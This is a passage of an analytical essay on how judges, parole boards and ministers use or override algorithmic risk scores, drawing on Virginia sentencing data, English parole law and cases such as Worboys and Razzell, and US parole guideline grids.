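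Judges could ignore the box. They also had a stronger claim than a parole board does to consider what punishment a defendant deserved, because no earlier judge had decided it. New Jersey's objection about double counting therefore has much less force at sentencing. Garrett notes that sentencing systems that use risk assessment have generally adopted limiting retributivism, which lets risk affect a sentence only within the range the defendant deserves. If young people deserve less punishment, their whole range should be lower, whatever their risk scores.

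### What changed when judges saw the scores

Defendants one point below the cut-off are almost the same as those one point above it, except for the ticked box. Comparing the two groups therefore shows that judges responded to the recommendation. According to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published paper, defendants just above the cut-off received sentences 1.75 months longer, compared with an average sentence of just under 11 months. In the 2019 version, they were also 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison.

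Judges still often departed from the tool's recommendations. In the 2019 figures, they diverted only 44% of the defendants it recommended for diversion and 16% of those it did not.

To find the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants before and after July 2002. They then subtracted the change over the same period among defendants the tool didn't cover, to remove the effect of anything that influenced sentencing in general. Incarceration rose by an estimated 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The tool was supposed to reduce incarceration, but judges apparently treated the absence of a recommendation as a bad sign, so harsher sentences above the cut-off cancelled out the diversions below it. A separate tool for sex offenders also failed to work as designed. It could only lengthen the recommended sentence, but after the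 state introduced it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, according to the 2019 version, perhaps because a low score protected judges from political criticism for leniency.

The share of defendants with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, even though jail time had shifted from people with low scores to people with high ones, which should have reduced reoffending. The standard error is 0.55, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of nearly 2. When Stevenson and Doleac counted the three years from release instead, the rise was 1.6 points and statistically significant.

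### Which defendants received leniency

The results were disappointing partly because judges treated defendants with the same score differently. The appendix compares defendants who had the same risk score, guideline recommendation and judge. It also adjusts for a second forecast of reoffending, which the researchers built from many more facts, including exact age and race.

| Characteristic of the defendant | Sentence compared with otherwise similar defendants |
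|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

The calculation treats anyone who avoided jail as having served two weeks, so the percentages reflect both whether judges jailed people and for how long.

Exaggerated risk scores do not seem to explain why the judges were lenient to young defendants. If the tool had exaggerated these defendants' risk, the second forecast should have captured much of the error, and the discount for youth should have shrunk after the adjustment. It stayed at about 23%. The tool also gave the same 13 points to an 18-year-old and a 29-year-old, although risk usually falls between those ages. A judge correcting for that would have been harsher on the youngest defendants than the score indicated.

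Judges may instead have thought that jail would turn a young person into a more serious criminal. That would also be a forecast, but one the score doesn't provide. Stevenson and Doleac tested this idea in 2019 with defendants near the cut-off. Those just above it, who spent more time in jail, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. If jail had made people much more criminal, this group should have done worse over the longer period. The estimates for defendants under 23 were similar but too imprecise to settle the question.

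The most likely explanation is therefore that judges considered young defendants less to blame. Their leniency matches a long legal tradition. Stevenson and Doleac note that every American state has a separate justice system for people below a certain age, usually 18, and that several states have laws that call for more lenient treatment of young adults. The published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), describes the systematic departures only as "suggestive of alternative objectives". Most felony convictions came from guilty pleas, in which prosecutors often negotiated the sentence, so some of the leniency may have been theirs. Even so, error correction can't easily explain a departure that is this large, goes against the forecast and follows a principle the courts already recognized. This departure is the best evidence that some overseers add their own values to decisions,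 as they should under the value-injection account.

If jail prevents some crime, diverting young people with high scores from jail allows some of that crime to happen. Stevenson and Doleac did not estimate how much, because that would have required guessing what jailed defendants would have done if free. The increase in crime may have been small, since the tool was a weak predictor. Its AUC was 0.579, far below the 0.64 to 0.73 of the pretrial tools, partly because it covered only people with similar, fairly minor offences. The researchers' own machine-learning model reached only 0.591. With forecasts this weak, even judges who cared only about reoffending might not have reduced it by much.

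A defender of error correction could accept leniency to the young and still object to leaving it to individual judges. The sentencing commission could set a separate cut-off for people under 23, which would make that leniency a public rule and leave judges to correct mistakes. The commission has revised the tool before, removing employment and marital status after 2013, and the researchers found no resulting change in incarceration, racial disparities or reoffending. A fixed rule would be more consistent, but it would treat a 22-year-old who ran a fraud the same as a 19-year-old whose friends talked him into a theft. Youth reduces blame because young people are usually less mature, and a judge can sometimes see how mature a particular defendant is.

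### What strict adherence would have done

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Because the tool left some sentences open, they tried four versions. In the simplest, every defendant below the cut-off avoids jail. In the other three, some of these defendants get 12 months in jail, defendants above the cut-off get the average sentence for people with the same score and guideline recommendation, or both changes apply.

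| Change in the rate of incarceration | What happened | If judges had followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible defendants | Up 1 point | Between 19 points down and 5 up |
| Under-23s, relative to older defendants | Up 4 to 5 points | Up 8 to 16 points |
| Black defendants, relative to white | Between no change and 3 points down | Between 2 points down and 3 up |

Incarceration fell in three of the four versions. The exception is probably a by-product of using averages. An average of some jail terms and some diversions is greater than zero, so everyone above the cut-off counts as jailed.

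The published paper concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. However, the table's figures for young people are relative to older defendants. In the simplest version of strict adherence, incarceration falls by 19 points overall, while the gap between young and old widens by 12. Since about a quarter of defendants were under 23, this implies that young people would also have gone to jail less often, by roughly 10 points, a much smaller drop than for everybody else. The judges' discretion limited the harm to young people relative to older ones, but the judges also refused most of the recommended diversions. Someone who cared mainly about keeping young people out of jail might have preferred the simplest version to what the judges did. In the other versions, young defendants would have gained very little or lost.

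### Longer sentences for Black defendants

Black defendants received sentences about 27% longer than other defendants with the same risk score. Adjusting for the guideline recommendation, which reflects the offence and the criminal record, removes roughly two-fifths of that gap. The remaining 13% is hard to justify as error correction. The second forecast could use race as a predictor, so if Black defendants had reoffended more often than white defendants with the same records, adjusting for that forecast should have narrowed the gap, but it made almost no difference.

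Other studies find similar gaps, though not always among the same defendants. In the 2019 version, judges were about 3 points less likely to divert Black defendants among those with high scores, but there was no statistically significant difference among those with low scores. Yi-Jen Ho, a management professor, examined more than 50,000 Virginia convictions and did find a gap among low-risk defendants. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, when the tool recommended alternatives to jail, judges disproportionately refused them for Black defendants, and Black defendants' jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white defendants. In bail cases, Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. Such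 a gap can arise even if each judge treats the two groups alike, if the judges who ignore recommendations see more Black defendants. This can't explain the 13% in Virginia, because that figure compares defendants who had the same judge.

Ho also reports that among offenders recommended for diversion, about 14% reoffended when the judge followed the recommendation and nearly 26% when the judge chose incarceration instead. He concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. But judges may have jailed the riskier people, in which case they were drawing on useful information that the tool lacked.

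Introducing the tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state. Judges had already been giving Black defendants longer sentences, and continued to do so.

### A test that accepts youth and rejects race

A mandate that only told judges to add values would permit both leniency toward young defendants and harsher treatment of Black defendants. The legislature could not approve or forbid every possible value, because the list would be endless, and a judge who treats Black defendants more harshly is unlikely to admit it. It is easier to check where a value comes from and how judges apply it. Under this approach, a judge may depart from the score for a reason that can be written as a general rule, if the law already recognizes the rule and the judge applies it to everyone it covers.

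One test of a judge's departure from the risk score is whether an American legislature could lawfully enact it as a rule. Leniency to young defendants passes if judges give it equally to young Black and young white defendants, while longer sentences for Black defendants clearly fail. Leniency to women is a harder case. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may hesitate to separate mothers from their children. A rule about children who depend on the defendant might pass, but it would have to cover fathers as well. Applying this test does not require deciding how much leniency a 19-year-old deserves.

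Equal application matters most, because a judge who is harsher to Black defendants will cite something else, such as a bad attitude or the seriousness of the offence. An auditor would need to check whether white defendants with the same attitude also went to jail. The comparison in the appendix is a rough version of this check. It may miss relevant facts, such as the quality of the defence lawyer, so it can't prove discrimination, but it can show where judges should explain their decisions.

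Virginia's rules make such an audit difficult because they did not require reasons for the more suspicious departures from the score. Judges had to explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, and the tool added diversion to the sentences that counted as inside them. A judge therefore had to justify diverting a 20-year-old with a high score, a more defensible departure, but not jailing a low-risk Black defendant within the ordinary range.

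Even a consistent rule can be unfair. A rule that gave harsher sentences to anyone without a job would treat all unemployed people alike, but it would still fall more heavily on Black defendants if a larger share of them were unemployed. Requiring that the law already recognize the reason for a departure gives some protection, but only as much as the law provides.

### Whether seeing a score changes the overseer's values

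If judges are supposed to supply the values that a score omits, it matters whether seeing the score changes how they weigh those values. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) tested this in an experiment with 2,140 members of the public. Participants acted as officials deciding whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans. The experiment compared decisions made with and without a risk assessment, examining both how accurately participants estimated risk and how they used those estimates.

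In the pretrial setting, the risk assessment made participants more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. For example, suppose people think one group of defendants has an average risk of 40% and another 30%. If each extra point of perceived risk raises the chance of detention by one point, their detention rates differ by 10 points. If it raises the chance by 1.2 points instead, the difference grows to 12 points, even though people's estimates of risk haven't changed. In the loan setting, the risk assessment made participants more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

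In the example of the two thieves, the judge jailed a defendant when 5*p* + *b* was above 1. A risk score is supposed to improve *p*. Green and Chen's results suggest that it can also raise the weight on *p* above 5, so *b* has less influence on the decision. A legislature that gives judges a score and relies on them for mercy may therefore reduce mercy without voting to do so.

The effects were fairly small, and the participants were not judges. They had no legal training, and their answers did not affect any real defendant or borrower. However, Stevenson and Doleac cite an experiment by Skeem and colleagues in which practicing judges read hypothetical cases, and risk assessments increased the difference between their sentences for richer and poorer defendants.

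The Virginia records are consistent with Green and Chen's finding but don't confirm it. After the tool arrived, defendants under 23 became 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to go to jail relative to older defendants. Judges may have learned that young people were riskier than they had thought, or started giving risk more weight relative to blame. At least one judge distrusted the tool, comparing it to a psychic, and the scores seem to have lost much of their influence over time. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero.

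## Public confidence and victims in England and Wales

The Virginia judges weighed blame and risk in a single decision, so it was hard to tell how much each had counted. In England and Wales, different people decide the two questions. A judge who passes a life sentence also sets a minimum term, known as the tariff, as punishment for the crime. Once that term ends, the Parole Board decides whether the prisoner is safe to release. Ministers have separate powers, and some have let them consider public confidence, which the board may not consider.

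### One question for the Parole Board

The board must not release a life prisoner unless it is satisfied that detention is no longer necessary to protect the public. *The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2025* (2025) brought a statutory definition of this test into force on 3 February 2025. Under this definition, there must be "no more than a minimal risk" that the prisoner would commit another offence causing serious harm. Official notes to the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* (2024) describe the definition as clarifying the existing test.

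Like New Jersey's 1979 Act, this test limits the board to a forecast. But the threshold for refusing release is much lower, and doubt counts against the prisoner. Although Parliament did not put a figure on "minimal", a prisoner with a 5% chance of killing somebody, whom New Jersey's board should release, would almost certainly stay in prison in England.

The board may not weigh risk against anything else. Cheema-Grubb (2026) explains in *Secretary of State for Justice v Glyn Razzell* that years served beyond the minimum term do not count in favour of release, and that refusing release is not meant to punish the crime further. The seriousness of the original offence comes first on the statutory list of factors, but it counts only as evidence of what the prisoner might do next.

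| Decision | Who makes it | What may count |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the minimum term | Sentencing judge | Punishment for the offence |
| Release after the minimum term | Parole Board | Risk to the public |
| Move to an open prison | Minister, on the board's advice | Risk and progress, plus public confidence in 2022–23 |
| Referral of a release to the High Court | Minister | Public confidence, plus doubt about the risk |
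| Outcome of the referral | High Court judge | Risk to the public |

### The public-confidence criterion for open prisons

Open prisons have few physical barriers, and people held there can go out on temporary licence to work or see their families. For life prisoners, time in an open prison is usually the last stage before release, and it lets the Parole Board see how they behave with more freedom. The board has the final say on release unless a minister challenges its decision, but it only advises on moves to open prisons. The High Court sets out this distinction in *Tompson v The Secretary of State for Justice* (2025).

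Until 2022, the Ministry of Justice told the Parole Board to make a balanced assessment of risks and benefits, and the ministry accepted most of the board's recommendations, according to the Prison Reform Trust's *Alex Chalk reverses Dominic Raab's damaging changes to open conditions transfers*. On 6 June 2022 Dominic Raab, then justice secretary, introduced three conditions for transfers to open prisons, which the Ministry of Justice (2022) had announced the day before. The prisoner had to be unlikely to abscond, time in an open prison had to be "essential" to inform later release decisions and prepare for release, and the transfer must "not undermine public confidence in the Criminal Justice System".

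The default also changed. Under the old policy, the minister would consider rejecting a recommendation if certain conditions applied, while under the new one the minister would accept it *only* if certain conditions applied, according to a High Court judgment published by the National Archives.

The board had no part in judging public confidence. In a September 2022 letter, a minister at the Ministry of Justice (2022) explained that this was the responsibility of the justice secretary or approved officials. The minister said these officials would get no additional training because they were already experienced in reviewing the board's recommendations. The three conditions included no method for judging whether a transfer would damage public confidence.

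Rejections soon became normal. Martin Jones, the board's chief executive, said in *Parole chief warns fewer prisoners are getting tested*, published by the Prison Reform Trust, a campaigning charity, that the minister and officials had turned down the board's advice "in nearly nine out of every 10 cases". In the House of Lords in May 2023, Lord Bellamy, a justice minister, mainly blamed the board for not following the "essential" condition (Hansard's *Parole Board Recommendations* (2023)). The Trust reports in *Open conditions* that the public-confidence condition also led to a large number of rejections. Ministers had sometimes overruled strong recommendations before either condition existed. In April 2022 the justice secretary refused to move Stephen Wynne, a convicted murderer, although the board and all six professionals who gave evidence supported the move (High Court's *Stephen Wynne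 v Justice Secretary* (2023)).

Alex Chalk, who replaced Raab, removed both disputed conditions in the summer of 2023. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Secretary of State's Directions to the Parole Board 1 August 2023* (2023), a prisoner must have made enough progress in reducing risk, be unlikely to abscond, and have a "wholly persuasive case" for the move. A minister could still consider public reaction when judging whether the case is wholly persuasive, but it is no longer a separate ground.

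A value that ministers add at one stage, such as the 2022 criterion, can make the forecast at the next stage less accurate. Suppose that 60 of 100 long-serving prisoners would behave well in an open prison and 40 would break the rules. The board would learn which are which if all of them went. If ministers keep them all in closed prisons, the board can't tell them apart, and it may have to refuse all 100 because it must be satisfied that the risk is minimal.

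### Where judges defer to the board

Prisoners can ask the High Court to review a minister's refusal. In the 2022 case Oakley, Mr Justice Chamberlain distinguished between two kinds of disagreement between a minister and the board. On some questions, such as whether a prisoner is telling the truth, the board has an advantage because it heard the witnesses, so a minister needs a very good reason to differ. Other questions involve balancing the prisoner's interests against the public's, and on these a minister may be at least as well placed as the board.

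A judgment about public confidence fits the second description. So while the criterion was in force, a minister who thought a prisoner was more dangerous than the board did had to justify that opinion in detail, but one who thought the public would object had more freedom. New York's *Foy* ruling creates a similar incentive.

Since the criterion was removed, the disputes have mostly been about risk, and ministers have lost some of them. The board recommended a prisoner named Goldsmith for open conditions in August 2023. The justice secretary refused, a judge set the refusal aside, and the justice secretary refused again in February 2025. Goldsmith complained that the new decision had not dealt with the court's earlier finding that the board had a "particular advantage". No5's *High Court quashes a decision of the Secretary of State* (2026) reports that he won a second time in June 2026, nearly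 three years after the board's recommendation.

In *Harvey*, another 2026 case, the prisoner had briefly admitted his guilt more than twenty years earlier because he had heard that denial might hurt his chances of release. A psychological assessment noted research suggesting that denial does not by itself increase risk. The judge quashed the minister's refusal to follow the board's advice, according to No5's *High Court quashes a decision to refuse a prisoner to be transferred* (2026).

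Ministers have also tried to control what the board hears. In 2022, staff guidance reproduced in *Bailey and Morris Annex A* (2023) told prison and probation staff not to comment on whether a prisoner met the release test or could be managed safely in the community. Two High Court judges upheld a challenge to the rule change and the guidance in March 2023 (*R (Bailey and Morris) v Secretary of State for Justice*, 2023). On the error-correction account, such interference is hard to defend, because staff who have supervised a prisoner for years are among the people most likely to have private information, and the guidance kept their conclusions from the panel making the forecast.

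### The Worboys case

Much of the political concern about public confidence in parole goes back to the case of John Worboys, a London taxi driver who drugged and sexually assaulted his passengers. In 2009 a jury convicted him of 19 offences against 12 women, and the judge imposed an indeterminate sentence with a minimum of eight years. Police suspected him of attacking many others. At the end of 2017 the Parole Board decided to release him, which caused a public outcry. The justice secretary, David Gauke, took legal advice and did not challenge the decision, but two of the victims challenged it.

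In March 2018 the High Court quashed the decision to release Worboys. The judges held that the board should have looked further into the wider allegations, which it could have used to test what he had told psychologists about his offending. They did not hold that the public's anger was a reason to detain him. They also struck down a blanket ban on the board disclosing information about its proceedings. The board's chair, Nick Hardwick, resigned under pressure from Gauke. Later that year a new panel refused release, and in 2019 Worboys admitted attacking four more women and received a life sentence.

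The case supports error correction more than it first appears to. The board's forecast rested on poor information, and the victims, who had better information, got it corrected. Public anger was useful because it drew attention to a bad decision, but it would not have been useful if the board had investigated properly and still found him safe.

The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in Pearce gave panels more guidance on allegations that never led to a conviction. A panel should first try to establish whether an allegation is true. If it can't, it should make findings about the surrounding circumstances, and if that is also impossible, it may give some weight to an allegation that has a serious possibility of being true. Considering such allegations can produce errors in the other direction. The board kept Siratillah Ford in prison partly because it thought he had probably taken part in a kidnapping,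 although no witness had identified him and only a link to a car placed him at the scene. *"Considerable Caution" in Approaching Unproven Allegations and Drill Music* (2026), on the Administrative Court Blog, reports that a judge quashed that decision as irrational in October 2026.

### The power to send a release to the High Court

Since 31 December 2025, the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* has allowed the justice secretary to have certain release decisions referred to the High Court in cases of murder, rape, terrorism or causing the death of a child. For life prisoners, section 61 requires the justice secretary to think both that release would be likely to undermine public confidence in the parole system and that the High Court might not be satisfied that the prisoner is safe to release. The prisoner stays in prison while the judge decides.

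Public confidence therefore determines which releases a judge reviews, but it can't decide the outcome, because the judge considers only the same question about risk as the board. This is a cleaner arrangement than the open-prison test of 2022, under which a minister could accept that a prisoner was suitable and still refuse the move because of what the public might think.

The Ministry of Justice's policy, *Applicability of the Secretary of State Referral Power*, defines public confidence by the type of crime. A murder meets the condition if, for example, the victim was a police officer on duty, the motive was sexual or ideological, or the killer planned the murder of a child. The policy also includes a category for exceptional cases. Notoriety, press coverage, public campaigns, victims' views and unhappiness with the original sentence are not enough without wider evidence that the prisoner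 may be unsafe.

Nothing on this list depends on public opinion. The list closely resembles the aggravating features that judges use when they set the minimum term for murder, so "public confidence" in this policy mostly means the seriousness of the offence. Keeping a prisoner in prison on that basis would count seriousness twice. Using it to choose cases for review is easier to defend, because a mistake about someone who has already killed several people may be especially harmful.

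The minister can refer a release but not a refusal, though. Some prisoners' risk may be so close to the threshold that any decision-maker would be as likely to release as to refuse. Such a prisoner has a one in two chance of release if the board decides alone, but one in four if a judge must independently agree, even if neither decision-maker is biased. A legislature might want that extra caution, but it amounts to a lower risk threshold for certain crimes, and Parliament did not describe it as one.

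Before this power existed, a minister who disliked a release generally had to show that the board had acted unlawfully or irrationally, which is difficult. In June 2026 Mrs Justice Eady dismissed such a challenge to the release of Zenshen, a life prisoner, and Landmark Chambers' *Zenshen v Parole Board* (2026) notes that the test for irrationality remains strict. On a referral, the judge instead decides afresh. The High Court has held that prisoners can challenge a referral if the minister ignored the official policy, according to No5's *High Court clarifies the service requirements for the first case* (2026).

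In No5's *The Parole Board new powers and new challenges* (2025), Stuart Withers, a barrister who acts for prisoners, calls the power an attack on the board's independence. He also argues that the extra stage may breach the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles prisoners to a speedy decision by a court. The Sentencing Act 2026 goes further by providing for referrals of some decisions to release life prisoners unconditionally, although the Prison Reform Trust's *Sentencing Act receives Royal Assent* reported that start dates for several parts of the Act were still to come.

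### The first full hearing under the new power

Linda Razzell disappeared on her way to work in March 2002. A jury convicted her husband, Glyn, of murdering her, and the courts set a minimum term of 16 years, which ended in 2019. Nobody has found her body. He denies killing her and says she may still be alive.

By 2026 Razzell was 66, had spent more than eight years in an open prison and had completed 1,245 temporary releases. The professionals who gave evidence to the board favored release, some with serious reservations. After three refusals, the board directed his release in April. The justice secretary referred the decision as an exceptional case, citing Razzell's silence about the body, his lack of work on reducing his risk, and unproven allegations that he had been violent towards his wife. In August, Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb quashed the release.

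An official assessment, made using a system called OASys, had rated him a medium risk of causing serious harm. "Medium" means that a person could cause serious harm but is unlikely to do so unless circumstances change. The legal question is whether the risk is more than minimal, and a medium risk may or may not be, depending on how likely the change is and whether anybody would notice it.

The change to fear in Razzell's case was a new relationship. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance he would begin one, a 50% chance his supervisors would not find out, and a 10% chance he would then seriously harm the woman. If supervisors could prevent the harm whenever they knew, the total risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%. If he is better at hiding things and they would miss the relationship 80% of the time, the risk is 1.6%. The real disagreement was similar. The board and the judge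 largely agreed about Razzell's character, but disagreed about whether supervision would work on a man who would have to report the relationship himself and who, in Cheema-Grubb's view, was fundamentally dishonest.

This is a plausible correction of a forecast, but her information was no better than the board's. She heard no witnesses and read Razzell's evidence in a transcript, so the board had the advantage by the reasoning in Oakley. That advantage may be smaller than lawyers assume, given how badly Carroll's interviewers did in Pennsylvania. Still, the result alone can't establish that the second forecast was more accurate than the first, and there will be no outcome to check if Razzell stays in prison.

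### Three roles for victims

Victims of crime can affect a parole decision in three ways, and the rules in England and Wales allow only two of them.

First, victims can be **sources of evidence**. Linda Razzell had told the police about her husband's violence in 2000 and 2001, and her statements were central to the findings about his risk. The judge relied on these records in preference to the personal statements that relatives wrote later, with hindsight. A personal statement describes how the crime has affected someone, so it is a poor basis for deciding disputed facts. Linda's husband saw only a summary of two of the personal statements, because disclosure might have harmed the people who wrote them, though his lawyers saw the full text. Withholding a description of grief does a prisoner little harm, but he would find it hard to answer an accusation he had not seen.

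Victims are also **people who may need protection**. The decision-maker must have particular regard to their safety when forecasting what the prisoner might do, and in law they include close relatives of someone who was killed. The writer of one statement feared that Razzell would return to their house whatever conditions he was under. A ban on contact or on entering an area can reduce that danger. If no condition would be enough, the danger is a reason to refuse release.

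Victims are not entitled to seek further punishment through the Parole Board. A widow may be right that twenty years is too short for her husband's murder, but the board has no power to keep the prisoner in custody for that reason. David James Smith, who writes about crime, says in *Can Claims of Innocence be a Pathway to Parole?* (2026) that Razzell's release was not a decision for his wife's family "to make or to influence".

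Under Helen's Law, named after a woman whose killer never revealed where her body was, the Parole Board must consider a murderer's failure to disclose what he knows about the victim's remains, and his reasons for it. Many families want the law to mean that a killer who stays silent stays in prison. The judge in Razzell's case rejected that reading, saying that the relevance of his silence "is not punitive. It is evidential." She treated it as a sign of dishonesty, poor insight and a need for control, all of which bore on whether he would tell his supervisors about a new partner.

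His daughter Catherine understood the decision differently. In a statement published by AAFDA (2026), a charity for families bereaved by domestic abuse, she welcomed her father's continued imprisonment "for refusing to disclose where her body is". But the family's case was also partly evidential. According to Gaydio's *Glyn Razzell killer who will not reveal location of victim's body*, she argued that by withholding the information he was still abusing them and keeping power over them.

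The two readings differ on whether the prisoner could be released without revealing anything. The judge said he could, at least in principle. A future application could succeed whatever Razzell says about his conviction, provided that he deals with the risks and the board's findings about violence in the marriage. Under a punitive rule, such work would not help. Her conclusion is less clear, because it lists "the on-going harm being done to all the victims" among the reasons for refusing parole. She had explained elsewhere that this harm mattered because it showed a lack of empathy, and that it was not serious harm to life or limb. A reader who saw only the conclusion could think that the family's distress had counted in its own right.

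Treating silence as evidence also risks penalising innocent prisoners. Andrew Malkinson received a minimum term of seven years for a rape he did not commit and spent about a decade longer in prison, protesting his innocence. The board has to assume that every conviction is correct, so an innocent prisoner's truthful denial will look like a lie. Such prisoners are presumably rare, but the board can't tell which ones they are.

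### Whether victims' statements change decisions

The best-known studies are American, and their findings conflict. In a pilot study of Pennsylvania hearings from the early 1990s, Parsonage, Bernat and Helfgott found that the board refused parole in 43% of cases with victim testimony and 7% of cases without it. Victims may be more likely to testify in the worst cases, which would explain some of the gap. Morgan and Smith (2005) controlled for differences between Alabama cases and still found that victims' participation made refusal more likely. Caplan (2010) studied 820 prisoners in New Jersey and found that the crime, the prisoner's record and behavior in prison significantly predicted release, but victims' input did not.

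Caplan's result is consistent with New Jersey's limit on its board having worked, but it is only one study, and the states differ in many other ways. Even if victims' statements did make refusal more likely, that would not prove that a board had given in to a demand for punishment. A victim might describe threats that nobody else knew about, and a board that refused parole for that reason would be using private information. To tell the difference, researchers would have to separate statements that contain new facts about danger from those that describe suffering. If descriptions of suffering also made refusal more likely, an English panel influenced in the same way would be breaking its own rules.

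### Should public confidence count?

The argument for counting public confidence is that parole depends on public consent. Victims have to report crimes, witnesses have to testify, and voters have to tolerate the release of people who have done terrible things. Legislatures can also abolish parole, as Virginia did for most new offences. Suppose that releasing one notorious prisoner carries a 1 in 200 chance of provoking a law that keeps 1,000 others in prison for an extra year each. On average, the release would add five years of imprisonment for others, so delaying it by one year might reduce the total time that people spend locked up. A minister could make this argument without wanting to punish anyone further.

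One problem with detaining a prisoner to maintain public confidence is that he is held because of what other people might do. A louder campaign also strengthens the case for detention, which gives newspapers and politicians some power over a prisoner's liberty. Two men who committed the same crime and pose the same risk could get different decisions because one had a more photogenic victim. And much of the anger in such cases is about the original crime, for which the judge has already set a minimum term. New Jersey avoids these problems by giving public outrage no weight.

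The argument from consent also relies on data that nobody has. In 2022 and 2023, ministers were predicting whether individual transfers to open prisons "would undermine public confidence". Such forecasts are much harder to check than forecasts of reoffending, and no evidence could have proved the ministers wrong. A national survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not detect the effect of one man's move, and most such moves never reach the news. Surveys might pick up a change after a scandal as large as Worboys, but they would not show whether people objected to the release, the secrecy or the board's failure to investigate.

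A test of public confidence that relies on *actual* opinion includes reactions from people who know little about the case or the system. Hough and Roberts, using the 1996 British Crime Survey, found that most people underestimated how severely courts punished offenders. When respondents read about a real burglary, they proposed, on average, a shorter sentence than the burglar had received. A minister who followed the headlines would therefore sometimes be harsher than the public would want after reading the file.

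*Informed* opinion, meaning what reasonable people would think if they knew the facts and the law, avoids this problem but makes the public confidence criterion less useful. Informed people who accepted the board's test would lose confidence in a release mainly if the forecast was bad, and the board or a court can consider that directly. If they rejected the test because they thought the prisoner deserved longer, they would be objecting to the minimum term or to the law. The referral policy is closer to informed opinion than the 2022 test was, since it rules out press campaigns as a sufficient reason and requires evidence of a mistake about risk. But a minister can also inform the public by publishing the board's reasons and opening more hearings, which doesn't require keeping anyone in prison.

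## Seriousness written into the guidelines by the US Parole Commission and Alabama

English ministers kept prisoners out of open prisons for the sake of public confidence, with no rule on how much weight to give it. A government that wants a non-predictive value to affect release can instead fix its weight in advance in a published guideline and leave exceptional cases to the overseer. The US Parole Commission did this with the seriousness of the offence in the 1970s. Alabama's parole board also scores seriousness, but for years it refused parole to most of the people recommended for release under its own guidelines.

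### The federal grid

In the early 1970s the federal parole board, which Congress reorganized as the US Parole Commission in 1976, was criticized for making unpredictable decisions. A team led by the criminologists Don Gottfredson and Leslie Wilkins studied its past decisions and found that members relied mostly on how serious the offence was and how likely the prisoner was to stay out of trouble, along with conduct in prison. The board turned the first two into a table, with rows for levels of offence severity and columns for bands of risk. Each cell gave the range of months that a well-behaved prisoner would ordinarily serve before release.

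The columns came from the Salient Factor Score, a points system in which a *high* score means a low risk. The first version counted schooling and employment, but the Commission had dropped both by 1981. The 1981 version had six items and a maximum of ten points. Suppose a man commits a robbery at 24 (1 point of a possible 2). He has two earlier convictions (1 of 3) and has been in custody once before (1 of 2), and he was released less than three years before the robbery (0 of 1). He was not on probation or parole at the time (1 of 1) and has no history of heroin dependence (1 of 1). His total is 5, which is "fair".

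Robbery is normally in Category Five of the eight severity categories in the later table, which federal regulations still contain. Two of its rows look like this, in months:

| Severity | Very good (8–10) | Good (6–7) | Fair (4–5) | Poor (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category Three | Up to 10 | 12–16 | 18–24 | 24–32 |
| Category Five | 24–36 | 36–48 | 48–60 | 60–72 |

The robber can therefore expect to serve between 48 and 60 months, if his sentence allows it. With the same score and a Category Three offence, he would serve 18 to 24 months. The table explicitly adds about two and a half to three years for the seriousness of the crime. A robber with a perfect score still serves at least two years, even if he poses no danger. Anyone who thinks that is too long or too short can identify which number should change.

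The Commission could go above or below the range for "good cause". The 1976 Act required it to give the prisoner specific written reasons for a departure in either direction, whereas New York's rule on departures covers only refusals. Roughly four in five decisions or more stayed within the range. Federal appeal courts objected when the Commission used a fact to place an offence in a severity category and then used the same fact to exceed that category's range, because this counted the fact twice.

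Most of this design is compatible with both accounts of the overseer's job. The table's rows reflect the seriousness of the crime, which a risk score leaves out, so an official who follows the table has already given it weight. The official's own task is to spot cases that the table describes badly, such as a robber who is dying or one whose crime was far crueler than most robberies. Responding to the crueler robbery still requires a judgment about desert, so officials do more than forecast. But they must explain why the table's ordinary allowance for desert is wrong in that case.

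A grid also deals with a problem that troubled the courts in New Jersey and California, which is that an old crime never becomes less serious. In the federal table, seriousness adds a number of months, and once the prisoner has served them, it no longer delays release.

The main weakness is that the Commission based the table largely on its own past practice. The first ranges came from the time similar prisoners had served under earlier decisions. That made the policy visible and easy for officials to follow, but it didn't show that anybody outside the board had approved of it. Congress later abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987. Some states still use similar tables. The Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles combines a risk score with offence severity. It describes a recommendation, made after a 2015 review, to change a single cell, which covers high-risk prisoners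 with moderately severe offences.

### Alabama's scoresheet

The form in the Alabama Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines* (2020) instead gives an applicant points under six headings and adds them together. A higher total makes release less likely.

| Heading | Points |
|---|---|
| Severity of the offence | Low 0, moderate 1, high 2 |
| Risk score | Low 0, moderate 2, high 3, very high 5 |
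| Breaches of prison rules in the past year | None 0, non-violent 1, one violent 2, two or more violent 5 |
| Required programs | Completed or reasonable effort 0, no reasonable effort 2, refused or removed 3 |
| Plan for release | Complete 0, in development 1, none 2 |
| Views of victims, officials and the community | Support 0, neutral or none 1, opposition 2 |

The guidelines suggest parole for a total of 7 or less and refusal for 8 or more. The risk score normally comes from the Ohio Risk Assessment System, with a separate tool for sex offenders.

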